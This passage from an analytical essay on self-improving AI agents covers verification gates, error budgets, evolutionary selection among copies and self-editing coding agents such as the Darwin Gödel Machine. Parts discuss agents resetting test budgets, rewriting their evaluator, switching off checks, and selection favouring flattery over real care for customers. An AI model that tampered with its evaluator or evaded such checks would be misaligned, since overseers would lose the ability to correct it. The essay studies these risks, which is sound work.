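All this assumes that the agent does not tamper with the test. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the statistical test's code and the budget record in a *protected verification layer*, which no variant may rewrite or bypass. The budget record belongs there because an agent that could reset the test count would regain its full allowance each time. Changing the evaluator requires a separate argument that the new one is valid, and a certificate issued under the old rule cannot authorise the change. Schmidhuber's machine has no such boundary, since it may rewrite even its proof searcher once it proves that doing so is useful.

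The boundary is easy to maintain for the correspondence agent, because the firm can keep the test letters and the marking scheme on a computer that the agent cannot reach. For an upload that wants to change its character, it is harder to say who should control the evaluator. If an outside operator controls it, the operator decides what the upload may become. The upload could ask a saved copy of its earlier self to judge each change, but that copy would know nothing of the upload's life since it was saved, and may disapprove of changes that the upload has come to want for good reasons.

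Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, starts from a different question but reaches similar requirements. He asks when a successor's higher score is evidence that it will do better in use, and he calls for an error budget over the whole series of choices, fresh paired comparisons, and a justified allowance for differences between the test and real use. He is also cautious about using a trained model as the judge, because several calls to the same judge may share errors, so their agreement does not show that the judge is right.

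### What the certificates did in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a problem small enough that they knew the true effect of every change. A program estimates 36 integrals (areas under curves) by dividing each range into intervals, and it has seven settings for the number of intervals, from 8 to 64. Its score is the share of the integrals it estimates to within a given tolerance. Each run started at 16 intervals and lasted 40 rounds. In each round the program proposed a move to a nearby setting and screened it with eight paired comparisons, each running both settings on one randomly drawn integral. Under the stricter policies, a change that passed screening then went through a confirmation test with up to 1,024 pairs. The table gives the results of 2,000 runs for each policy at the looser of two tolerances.

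| Policy | Runs with a false commit | Integrals solved at the end | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test for each change | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then tests that share one 5% budget | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Refuse every change | none | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone led to a false commit in about three runs out of four, and each of those runs included a change that made the program worse. Certification led to no false commits in 2,000 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2 per cent, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. It raised the final score by less than two percentage points, probably because a later round could reverse a bad change. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no false commits and ended with the same score as the certified runs.

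The shared budget, on which the theorem depends, did no better here than an ordinary 5 per cent test for each change, and it used more comparisons. It did reduce false commits in a second set of simulations, where proposed changes could have a large benefit, a small benefit, no effect or a harmful effect. Depending on the setting, 3.35 to 3.95 per cent of runs contained a false commit with separate tests, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 per cent with the shared budget. Nearly all of that difference came from changes that had no effect. Separate tests let a harmful change through in at most one run out of 2,000.

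The shared budget also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gain was 0.10 on the simulation's scale, runs with the shared budget accepted an average of 0.32 beneficial changes, compared with 1.30 for runs with separate tests, and finished with about a quarter of the improvement. When the largest gain was 0.25, they finished only about 4 per cent behind. Some of the shortfall arose because the particular bet that Wu and colleagues used is poor at detecting small gains, but by the tenth attempt even the best possible test with the same number of comparisons would have missed most gains of 0.10.

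These results support confirming a change on fresh cases much more clearly than they support the shared budget. An agent that can roll back changes, and whose errors are mostly changes that have no effect, may reasonably prefer separate tests. The stricter shared budget makes more sense for changes that could disable the agent's ability to notice an error, but neither experiment included such changes.

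Wu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on an image classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. They trained it, made three copies, and trained the copies further at different learning rates (the size of the adjustment each training step makes). The copy that did best on the development images beat the incumbent there by 11.7 percentage points. On 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool of images, the gain was 11.9 points, so they adopted the copy. They then made three new copies of the adopted version, and the best of these gained 0.43 points on the development images. On fresh draws the gain disappeared. The copy got 401 images right that the incumbent got wrong, but got 405 wrong that the incumbent got right, so they refused the change. In a final check on a third set of images, the refused copy scored 0.04 points higher than its parent, so refusing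 it lost almost no accuracy.

Each confirmation in this run took about half a minute of computing, while training the three copies before it took more than an hour. This is a favourable case, because a classifier can process a photograph in a fraction of a second. The certificate shows only that this trained copy is better on this pool of images, not that lowering the learning rate is a good way to train. To test a change to how it learns, an agent would have to compare whole training runs.

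Even specialists can get the bookkeeping wrong. In their revision, Wu and colleagues say that two of their earlier results, on another set of images and on a simulated moon landing, should not count as certified improvements because the error bounds they had plotted did not support accepting the changes.

### Repeated small losses

Certifying a small improvement takes a lot of testing, so one alternative is to accept evidence that a change does no noticeable harm. Drug regulators have long used such a rule, passing a new drug if it is no worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. The new drug may be cheaper or have fewer side effects. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next comparison, quality can decline a little at a time while every drug passes, a problem statisticians call *bio-creep*.

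*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same effect in diagnostic software that its maker updates repeatedly. Each version was scored on sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). An update passed if neither score fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose. In one simulation, each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each update satisfies the rule, but two updates lower both scores by 1.25 points, and 20 updates lower them by 12.5. The decline occurred consistently when the rule compared each update only with the latest approved version.

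They propose comparing each new version with every version approved earlier. The second update in the simulation would then fail because it is worse than the original on both scores. Medical companies have to arrange for such comparisons, but a digital agent that keeps its snapshots can run all its earlier selves on the same test cases. If each new version were compared only with the first, an agent that had improved a great deal could lose nearly all the gain and still pass. In a simulation where updates alternately improved and deteriorated, that policy performed about as badly as approving everything.

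Schmidhuber's machine may also adopt changes that it proves are no worse, and it doesn't drift as a result because the proof allows no margin for loss. Tests that allow a margin can lead to drift. If the correspondence agent accepts ten cheaper memory systems in a row, and each gets one more letter in a hundred wrong than the last, the agent will get ten more in a hundred wrong, even though every test worked correctly.

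Feng and colleagues' error guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay much the same over time. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), covers cases where they shift.

### When the error budget runs out

Under a lifetime budget, later tests must get smaller and smaller shares, which can end self-improvement altogether. Suppose the correspondence agent confirms each change on 20 letters, with a reader picking the better of the two answers to each. A variant that is no better than the incumbent wins all 20 with a probability of about one in a million. Under the schedule above, with a budget of 5 per cent, the allowance falls below that at the 229th test, and from then on even a variant that won every comparison could not pass.

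Wu and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that each test uses limited evidence, meaning that no result can be more than *C* times as likely under a real improvement as under no improvement. The chance of accepting a real improvement at test *k* is then at most *C* × α<sub>*k*</sub>. Summed over an unlimited number of tests, this gives at most *C* × δ acceptances on average, so with probability one the acceptances eventually stop. The theorem does not give a useful limit on when they stop, because with 512 yes-or-no comparisons *C* can be as large as 2<sup>512</sup>.

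The agent can avoid this problem by gathering more evidence in later tests. With 25 letters instead of 20, a variant that won every comparison could still pass the thousandth test. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows slowly for changes with large effects, but the increase is a greater burden for changes with small effects, which need many more comparisons to begin with.

The agent can also renew the budget. In one of Feng and colleagues' policies, the limit applies to a moving window of 15 updates, and a test's share becomes available again once the test has left the window. In another, the developer earns extra allowance by showing that a new version is definitely better than the previous benchmark. Both policies kept bio-creep under control in their simulations without blocking many good updates. But renewing the budget gives up the lifetime guarantee. A limit of 0.2 expected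 bad approvals in 15 updates allows about two in 150, and the expected number keeps rising as long as the software changes. An agent with limited evidence per test therefore has to accept either that its improvement will eventually stop or that its total risk will keep growing.

### Certificates in a working agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) puts such certificates into a working software-engineering agent, built at JPMorgan Chase. The agent's language model stays fixed, but the agent may edit parts of its harness, such as the number of steps it may take on a task. A gate runs the old and new harness on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain that remains valid however often the agent checks it. The gate then subtracts a penalty for how far the edit has shifted the scores, because an agent that edits itself also changes the conditions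 under which it will be judged. It divides a fixed error budget over an unlimited number of edits, using a different schedule from the one above. Sengupta notes that a natural first choice of schedule would have exceeded the budget by 69 per cent without any visible sign.

The gate admits an edit if the final bound is no more than a small tolerance below zero. If the tolerance is above zero, the gate can admit slightly harmful edits, and because it compares each edit with the current version, a long series of them could gradually make the agent worse, a problem called bio-creep. Sengupta doesn't claim a safety proof for the whole method. Each statistical component has a proof in the literature, but Sengupta calls it an open question whether the guarantee holds when the agent proposes its own edits and each edit changes the conditions.

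The gate was also slow. One round took about 90 minutes, while all the agent's other self-improvement routines together took about 7, so Sengupta left the gate out of the full system. When he ran it alone on 52 real software repair tasks, it accepted no edits. He expects this kind of conservatism, and he limits its effect by letting the agent keep the best repair it has found for a task even when the gate rejects the harness that produced it.

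Less demanding checks usefully rejected some changes. Many of the agent's proposed repairs failed because they did not match the file they were meant to change. An obvious remedy was to strip stray formatting marks from the text. The system tested this on 34 recorded failures, found that it fixed none of them, and did not adopt it.

The best argument in the paper for having a gate comes from the run in which the gate accepted no edits. The agent solved 36 of the 52 tasks in that run, and 29 in a control run with all the self-improvement routines switched off. Since no edit had passed, both runs used the same configuration, and the difference of seven tasks was due to chance. The full system without the gate solved 34, and Sengupta credits its routines with the gain of five over the control, but that gain is smaller than the difference that chance produced between two identical agents.

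## The view that testing copies is evolution moved inside the agent

The previous section covered tests of one change at a time. A third group of writers looks at the whole series of changes, in which the best copy in each round becomes the parent of the next round's copies. This is close to how biologists describe a population under natural selection, and Shulman calls each batch of improved copies a "generation". If the comparison is sound, what the agent becomes after fifty rounds depends on which traits tend to accompany a high score, including traits nobody thought to test.

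### Whether the procedure meets the conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form and behaviour, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the third principle is stronger than selection requires. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage by then. Later versions of the list, including Lewontin's own, therefore require only variation, heredity and differences in reproduction.

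Each of the 100 variants of the correspondence agent carries a different edit, so there is variation among them. The edits need not be random. Godfrey-Smith says that evolution by natural selection can work on variation that is already biased towards useful changes, although selection may then explain less of the result.

Heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. A fork far exceeds that standard because it copies the whole parent. The case is more complicated when the agent applies the winning edit to the incumbent instead of switching to the winner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, philosophers of biology distinguish the *replicator*, which gets copied, from what David Hull called the *interactor*, which meets the environment as a whole and does well or badly there. Switching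 to the winner copies the whole variant that was tested, but applying the edit copies only part of it, and the winner's score may have depended partly on what it learned during the trial.

If there is a next round, the winner becomes the parent of all 100 variants in it and the other 99 have no descendants, so differences in reproduction are as large as they could be. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which a disease kills some individuals and nobody reproduces. The survivors are hardier on average, but he thinks it is largely right to regard such *culling* as a part of natural selection that is not sufficient alone. An agent that tests 100 memory systems in a single round and adopts the best has only culled.

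Selection doesn't require deleting the losers either. Lewontin notes that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth if one divides faster than the other. Testing copies therefore still involves selection if the rejected ones are kept running slowly in a virtual world, provided nobody copies them. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps all its working versions in an archive, but it still involves selection as long as some versions become parents more often than others.

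Selection also occurs inside single organisms. Lewontin describes Burnet's theory of immunity, in which the body contains many kinds of cells, each able to make one kind of antibody. A foreign substance reacts with the cell that matches it, and that cell multiplies. He also counts tumours as selection among cells, because cells that escape the normal controls on growth multiply and crowd out the rest. Immune cells that multiply in response to a foreign substance help the body, but tumour cells multiply for reasons unrelated to the body's health. In a digital agent, the scoring rule determines which variants multiply, so a bad rule can favour variants that harm the agent, as tumour cells harm the body.

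### Trial and error as a substitute for dying

The psychologist Donald Campbell (1916–1996) developed a general account of how selection can move inside an organism. Principia Cybernetica Web, a website on systems theory, breaks it down into three ideas. At the lowest level, a blind process produces new attempts with no foreknowledge of which will work, and the successful ones survive. What survives is stored as knowledge and serves as a *vicarious selector*, which stands in for the environment by ruling out new attempts that conflict with it before they meet the outside world. These selectors form a hierarchy, in which a selector can itself vary.

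Ordinary learning is the most familiar case of evolution moved inside the agent, according to a 1997 issue of the journal Evolution and Cognition dedicated to Campbell's memory. Natural selection has shaped animals so that what feels rewarding normally helps them survive and reproduce. An animal that burns its paw avoids fire from then on, without generations of its relatives having to die in fires first.

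Testing on copies fits well into such a hierarchy. The correspondence agent might drop some of its 100 ideas after thinking them over, drop others after a quick check on ten old letters, run full trials of the rest, and learn from its customers whether the winner is any good. Each step is a quicker, less reliable substitute for the next.

The philosopher Karl Popper held a similar view of science. According to *Popper and Darwinism* (2010), he was nearly seventy when he adopted Campbell's term "evolutionary epistemology" for it. Popper said that scientists try to let their false theories "die in their stead", whereas a believer, animal or human, perishes with the false belief. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses the remark as an epigraph.

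A trial copy is somewhere between an animal that dies of a bad trait and a theory that is rejected. If a variant with a poor memory module fails, the agent has lost hardly more than a scientist who gives up a hypothesis. But if an upload tests a change to its character on a copy and the change fails, another upload dies in its place.

Campbell's account is disputed even for human thought. Gabora (2013) argues that an artist's successive sketches are not a generation of variants that selection could choose among, because each sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next. This objection seems right for an agent that repeatedly edits itself in place, since each edit may change what it counts as an improvement. Forking avoids the problem within a round, because all the variants start from the same parent and are scored by the same rule. The problem returns between rounds if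 the winning variant writes the rule for the next round.

### How much work the selection does

Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) is an attack on loose talk about evolution. Yudkowsky was replying to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He asks how much pressure there would be, and answers with an equation due to George Price:

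change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait).

*Relative fitness* is the number of offspring an individual leaves divided by the average number. The *covariance* is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. It is zero when the two are unrelated or when every individual has the same amount of the trait. This simple form of the equation assumes that offspring inherit the trait in full.

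Firms compete, vary and go bankrupt, but a firm's offshoots need not resemble it, so whatever made the parent successful fades within a few generations. Bankruptcy removes some incompetent firms, but improvements do not accumulate. Yudkowsky compares this to stars that explode early, whose absence from the night sky does not make later stars burn longer. Living things can evolve complicated features because DNA copies itself with only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage therefore lasts for the 768 generations it needs to spread, after which another gene that depends on it can arise.

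He ends by listing the requirements for selection strong enough to produce complex adaptations. Entities must replicate, and they must differ substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. Characteristics must stay correlated with reproduction and be inherited accurately over many generations. A large part of the population must be newly born at any time, and all of this must repeat many times.

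Yudkowsky's list is easy to apply to agents that test copies of themselves, although he was not discussing them. These agents replicate and inherit more accurately than any animal, and every round replaces nearly the whole population. The correlation between characteristics and reproduction lasts only while the scoring rule stays much the same. Most agents would fall short on the number of repetitions. Xiong and colleagues' search for memory designs, for instance, ran for 11 rounds.

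The same point can be made in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Choosing one variant out of 100 supplies log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits. Choosing the best of Xiong and colleagues' 43 memory designs supplied 5.4 bits. A working memory system written as program code contains far more information than that, so nearly all of it came from the language model that wrote the designs. Selection alone, at 6.6 bits a round, would need 151 rounds to provide 1,000 bits. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about firms, whose complicated features come mostly from human intelligence, while selection by bankruptcy adds a handful of bits.

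This is a good argument that trials alone do not design anything, but a weaker argument that they are harmless, because damage takes much less information than construction. A comment under the essay gives the example of tiny self-copying machines built with a separate circuit that stops the copying. If one machine loses the circuit, its descendants multiply without limit after a single step of selection. Similarly, one small edit might remove an agent's reluctance to mislead customers or its willingness to undo a change. If the edited variant happens to score highest, one round of trials is enough to select it.

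### Breeding

Some would compare the procedure to breeding rather than wild evolution, because the agent writes the changes and picks the rule for choosing among them, much as a farmer picks which cows to mate.

The agent's changes are therefore neither blind in Campbell's sense nor fully informed. *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) describes each idea in a set by how likely the thinker was to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. An agent that knew which of its 100 memory systems would work would not need the trial, while one that knew nothing would be making random changes to program code, most of which would break it. Kohavi's companies were between these extremes.

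Breeding is still selection. Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, since preference and choice play a key part in many "natural" cases too. Price's equation is the same whether a drought or a farmer determines which individuals reproduce. The comparison with breeding adds that somebody can change the rule for selection if the results are unwelcome.

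The evolutionary view also obscures something peculiar to digital agents. Unlike a cow selected by a farmer, a variant that an agent commits takes over as the breeder. It proposes the next changes and, unless somebody else controls the scoring rule, also decides what counts as better. If an edit has made it slightly less patient, it may give speed more weight in the next round, and the winner of that round may give speed more weight still. Keeping the evaluator where no variant can rewrite it, as Wu and colleagues do, prevents this, but then the agent cannot correct a faulty rule by itself.

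### A trait that nobody scores

Suppose the correspondence agent scores its variants on how quickly and accurately they answer letters, and nobody scores patience with difficult customers. To use invented numbers, the incumbent's patience rates 50 out of 100, and the variants' ratings are spread around 50 with a standard deviation of 4 points. Patient answers take a little longer, so patience and score have a correlation of −0.2, which is too weak to notice by looking at a few variants.

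The agent keeps the best of 100 variants, which on a bell curve means a score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A variant that far above the mean in score will on average be

0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5

standard deviations below the mean in patience, which here is 2 points. Price's equation gives the same answer. The winner has 100 offspring where the average is one, so its relative fitness is 100 and everyone else's is zero, and the covariance then works out as the winner's patience minus the average patience.

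If this continues for ten rounds, patience falls from 50 to about 30. This assumes that each generation inherits the winner's patience in full; if it inherited only half the difference, patience would fall half as fast. It also assumes that each round produces new variation, spread as widely around the new incumbent as before, and that the correlation stays at −0.2 as patience declines. The correlation might change, because a very impatient agent may start to misread letters and lose accuracy too. The drop also depends on the spread of 4 points, because patience falls by half a standard deviation each round. Changes to a memory system may hardly affect patience, which would make the drop tiny, but changes to an upload's temperament could affect it a great deal.

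The decline is hard to see at first because patience rises by chance in about three rounds out of ten. After ten rounds, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of being higher than at the start. The certificates in the previous section would not reveal the decline, since each winner is better on the measure that its certificate covers.

Dividing the computing power into more rounds speeds up both effects. Under the same assumptions, ten rounds of ten variants raise the score by 15.4 standard deviations and reduce patience by about 12 points, compared with 2.5 standard deviations and 2 points for one round of 100. In both cases the agent loses one unit of patience for every five units of score it gains, so it cannot avoid the loss by going faster or slower.

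The agent can stop patience from falling, with little loss in the original score, by scoring patience too. If it adds 0.2 times patience to the score, with both measured in standard deviations, the combined score has no correlation with patience, which then stops falling on average. The original score rises by 2.46 standard deviations a round instead of 2.51, or 2 per cent less. If the agent gives patience and the original score equal weight, both rise by about 1.6 standard deviations a round.

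Holding patience steady sacrifices more of the gain in score when patience is measured poorly. If the measure has a correlation of only 0.5 with real patience, and its errors are unrelated to the score, the agent has to give it a weight of 0.4 and loses about 8 per cent of the gain. Even with a weight that holds average patience steady, the winner of each round may happen to be slightly more or less patient than its parent, and after ten rounds these differences typically add up to 13 points in either direction. To prevent that, the agent could reject every variant less patient than the incumbent, but this would lose nearly a fifth of the gain in score and raise patience by roughly 2.6 points a round.

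The agent can also record a trait without scoring it. With 100 variants, it could estimate the correlation to within about 0.1, so a single round would be enough to suggest a problem. All these remedies require someone to have thought of patience. An agent has many traits and is much more likely to check those that have already caused trouble.

### Gwern's outer loop

Patience declines in the example because only the agent's own score decides each round. Gwern asks what should ground such a score, and argues that many systems learn on two levels. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, acts on real results but provides very little information. A fast inner process, such as a brain or a company's planning department, learns far more from each experience but may pursue the wrong goal.

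A firm that learned only from bankruptcy would get one bit of feedback on billions of decisions and could not tell which ones had ruined it. Learning inside an agent can be much faster. A program that builds a model of a pole on a moving cart and plans with it can learn to balance the pole in as few as 10 attempts, while more standard trial-and-error methods can struggle to learn this in 10,000. That planning method needs too much computing for much harder problems.

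Gwern's best example is a set of agents that DeepMind trained to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. The goal was for the team to win, but a single win or loss gives almost no guidance about the many moves that led to it. Each agent therefore learned from points it earned during play, such as for taking flags. An agent can collect many points while neglecting its team, so the researchers added an outer level. After each set of matches, they compared the 30 agents by match results and replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger. The alterations changed how the agents valued different kinds of points, so the outer process was selecting among inner scoring rules. Gwern expects that without this outer process, the agents might play for themselves or go for early gains that lose the match.

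The improvements such an outer process produces may not be visible at the start. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), neural networks that had gone through simulated natural selection initially performed about as well as an unoptimised baseline, but quickly reached the best performance with further training. A trial that measured only initial performance would have found little difference between them.

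For the correspondence agent, the trials are the inner process and customers' decisions to stay or leave are the outer one. Suppose the model that marks the letters gives long ones higher scores, but customers don't prefer them. Variants that write longer letters will keep winning the trials, and the agent will find out when customers leave. On Gwern's view, the agent should keep the trials, because it learns too slowly from customers, but it should regularly check the scoring rule against results it cannot influence. Gwern thinks people can and should rely less on the outer process as inner ones improve, but shouldn't abandon it while the two still lead to different results.

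The agent also must not be able to switch off the check. Gwern thinks this is why pain hurts, and cites a project that made gloves and socks to warn people who cannot feel pain, such as leprosy patients, of dangerous heat and pressure. Patients ignored the warnings, so the developers added electric shocks. Some patients then turned the device off, did the harmful thing and turned it back on. An agent that can edit its own evaluator could do the same.

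In biology, selection at an outer level sometimes holds selection at an inner level in check. In Lewontin's example of a mutant mould, an altered particle inside the cells multiplies faster than the normal one. But a mould with only altered particles dies, so selection among whole moulds preserves the mixture.

The mould example also shows that such a backstop needs a population, since many moulds have to live and die before selection among them can do anything. An agent that is the only one of its kind learns nothing from its own bankruptcy. Gwern agrees with Yudkowsky that firms don't evolve the way living things do, because they cannot copy themselves, but expects that this could change as firms turn into software. Digital agents could copy themselves from the start, so populations of rival agents could provide an outer process, and those rivals might also push an agent to change its scoring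 rule.

I think the more serious difficulty is that the outer process may correct an agent towards something other than what the agent cares about. Gwern calls the outer test the ground truth, which is reasonable for an organism or a firm, since each exists only as long as it passes. Bankruptcy would correct the agent's taste for long letters, but it would also remove a habit of spending an hour on a lonely customer who never buys anything. If the agent values that hour, losing the habit makes it worse by its own standards.

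### Selecting designs and selecting goals

Calling the procedure *internal selection* means only that, over repeated rounds, the agent's heritable traits shift in whatever direction accompanies a high score. The edits need not be random, and the variants need not compete with each other or know that they are in a trial. The term also does not imply that the agent will get better at spreading copies of itself, unless the scoring rule rewards that.

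The term does not predict anything by itself either. Price's equation holds for any population that meets its assumptions, so an agent's history will always fit it afterwards. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter on Campbell's ideas, similarly concedes that selection as a theory of knowledge may be true by definition unless someone states it in a form that could turn out false. A testable claim about an agent would require estimating correlations, such as the one between patience and score, before the rounds begin, then checking whether the trait changes as expected.

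The worrying version of the view concerns goals, and it is easy to confuse with the harmless version, which concerns designs. When the correspondence agent compares 100 memory systems, it is choosing between designs. The variants all have the same goals and differ in how well they can achieve them. If the agent chooses badly, it ends up with a worse memory but still wants a better one, so it has a reason to go back to the old snapshot.

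If it instead tests 100 changes to its attitude towards customers and keeps whichever variant gets the highest satisfaction ratings, it is selecting *goals*. A variant that cares about customers and a variant that cares only about ratings may write almost the same letters for ten days. If the second flatters slightly more and gets slightly higher ratings, it becomes the incumbent and, like Sotala's upload, has no wish to undo the change.

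An agent judges any proposed change of goals by the goals it has now, as in Yudkowsky's murder pill example from the previous section, and this seems to offer some protection. But a performance score does not include that judgment. The agent would have to examine what each variant wants as well as what it does, much as Shulman would check an upload's loyalties. Otherwise goals can change as a side effect of selecting designs, as patience did.

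Another option is to keep the agent's goals from varying at all. Yudkowsky describes a proposal to encrypt the copying instructions of self-replicating machines so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. No machine could then pass on a slightly altered version, so selection would have no heritable variation in the instructions to act on. An agent could do something similar with a written list of its aims by requiring every variant to carry an identical copy. This works for the machines because engineers know where the instructions are. Nobody can yet locate the goals in an upload's brain or a language model's weights, and a variant may come to interpret an unchanged list differently.

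## How tested changes have held up in self-editing software agents

Since 2025, several research groups have let coding agents edit themselves over many rounds, which provides some evidence on whether changes that win a trial are real improvements. A winning change may help only on the tasks in the trial. It may also score well because it uses more computing power, which the agent could have used without changing itself. When many variants are tested, one may win by luck.

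### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix reported problems in existing Python projects, and in Polyglot, it must write mostly single-file programs in several languages. On SWE-bench, the search started from one simple agent running on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could run commands, but its file-editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file.

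In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of versions that can still edit code. It favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

and the system picks it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of its tasks.

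A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It is prompted to propose one improvement that is not specific to that task, and the parent adds the improvement to its own code. The model also receives the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so an edit could in principle have put answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

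A new agent that passes the 10-task check attempts 50 more SWE-bench tasks. If it solves over 40 per cent of the 60 tasks so far and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140, for 200 in all. Testing in stages saves a lot of money, because running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. The full run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the share solved rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain nearly a third smaller.

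Many of the successful edits were ordinary improvements to tools. One let the agent view chosen lines of a file and replace a single passage. Another made it attempt a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt, which uses more computing power per task.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
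| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent, unedited | 20.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the search gained 19 of the full system's 30 points even when the starting agent made every edit, so most of the gain did not require agents to become better at editing themselves. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that agents did become better at it, but they rest on a single run of the full system, which cost more than twice as much as the run without self-improvement. The 10-point difference on Polyglot is more convincing because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

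### Why keeping the losing variants helped

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. Both times, later edits produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. An agent that kept only the edits that raised its score would have ended that line at round 4.

A useful change can lower the score at first if the rest of the agent hasn't adapted to it. Two versions of the same idea can also perform very differently, as Zhang and colleagues found with tools for finer editing, whose results depended heavily on how they were programmed. Deleting the first poor attempt may therefore discard a good idea. Some drops in score may only reflect noise in small tests, and keeping those versions in the archive makes it possible to correct a wrong rejection.

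The version without an archive did badly because it always kept its latest variant, whatever its score, as long as that variant could edit code. The ablation is therefore evidence against editing the latest version in this way, which is a much worse rule than the one in the correspondence example, where the agent switches only to a variant that beats the current version. The version that always chose the best-scoring parent is a fairer comparison, and it finished about 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench.

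An agent can keep a weak variant without using it for its work. The correspondence agent, for example, could answer letters with its best memory system and still base its next trial copies on a weaker one.

### Whether the gains carried over

An agent that had only memorised its test tasks would do no better in other settings, so Zhang and colleagues changed the model, the benchmark and the programming language. Their harness had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of tasks with this harness, compared with 19.0 per cent with the starting one. With o3-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, the share rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. The evolved agent also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent.

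The agent that had evolved on Polyglot did worse. It solved 24.5 per cent of SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent. This agent had evolved using o3-mini. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced that model, the Polyglot score was 32.0 per cent with the original harness and 33.3 per cent with the evolved one. The gain was similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements are general, but a gain of about one point with the Claude models is weak support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already solve 32 per cent of Polyglot with the simplest harness, while o3-mini reached 30.7 per cent only after the search. The edits probably fixed difficulties with the original tools that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't. The improvements transferred better between programming languages. An agent evolved on Python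 tasks alone did about as well on other languages as one evolved on all of them.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest because the models behind them are several generations old and SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing as a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rates the benchmark as flawed. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent is still a comparison of two agents on the same model and tests, but the scores are now weak evidence of how good either agent was.

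### Good workers and good parents

The dips suggest that a trial score may be a poor guide to which variant will have the best descendants. The central finding of *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) is a mismatch between a coding agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. Earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, gave higher-scoring agents more chances to produce new versions, on the assumption that these agents would also make better changes.

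*Huxley-Gödel Machine* proposes judging an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants, instead of by its own score. Suppose agent A solves 45 per cent of tasks and its descendants average 42 per cent, while agent B solves 35 per cent and its descendants average 48 per cent. A search guided by each agent's own score would branch from A. The paper's metric combines the descendants' scores, so the search would branch from B.

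Measuring a new variant's potential requires creating and testing some of its children. An agent that adopts whichever variant scores best is measuring current performance instead, which takes less testing. The difference matters little if the correspondence agent changes its memory system once, but if it plans to keep improving for years, it should probably keep B as well as A.

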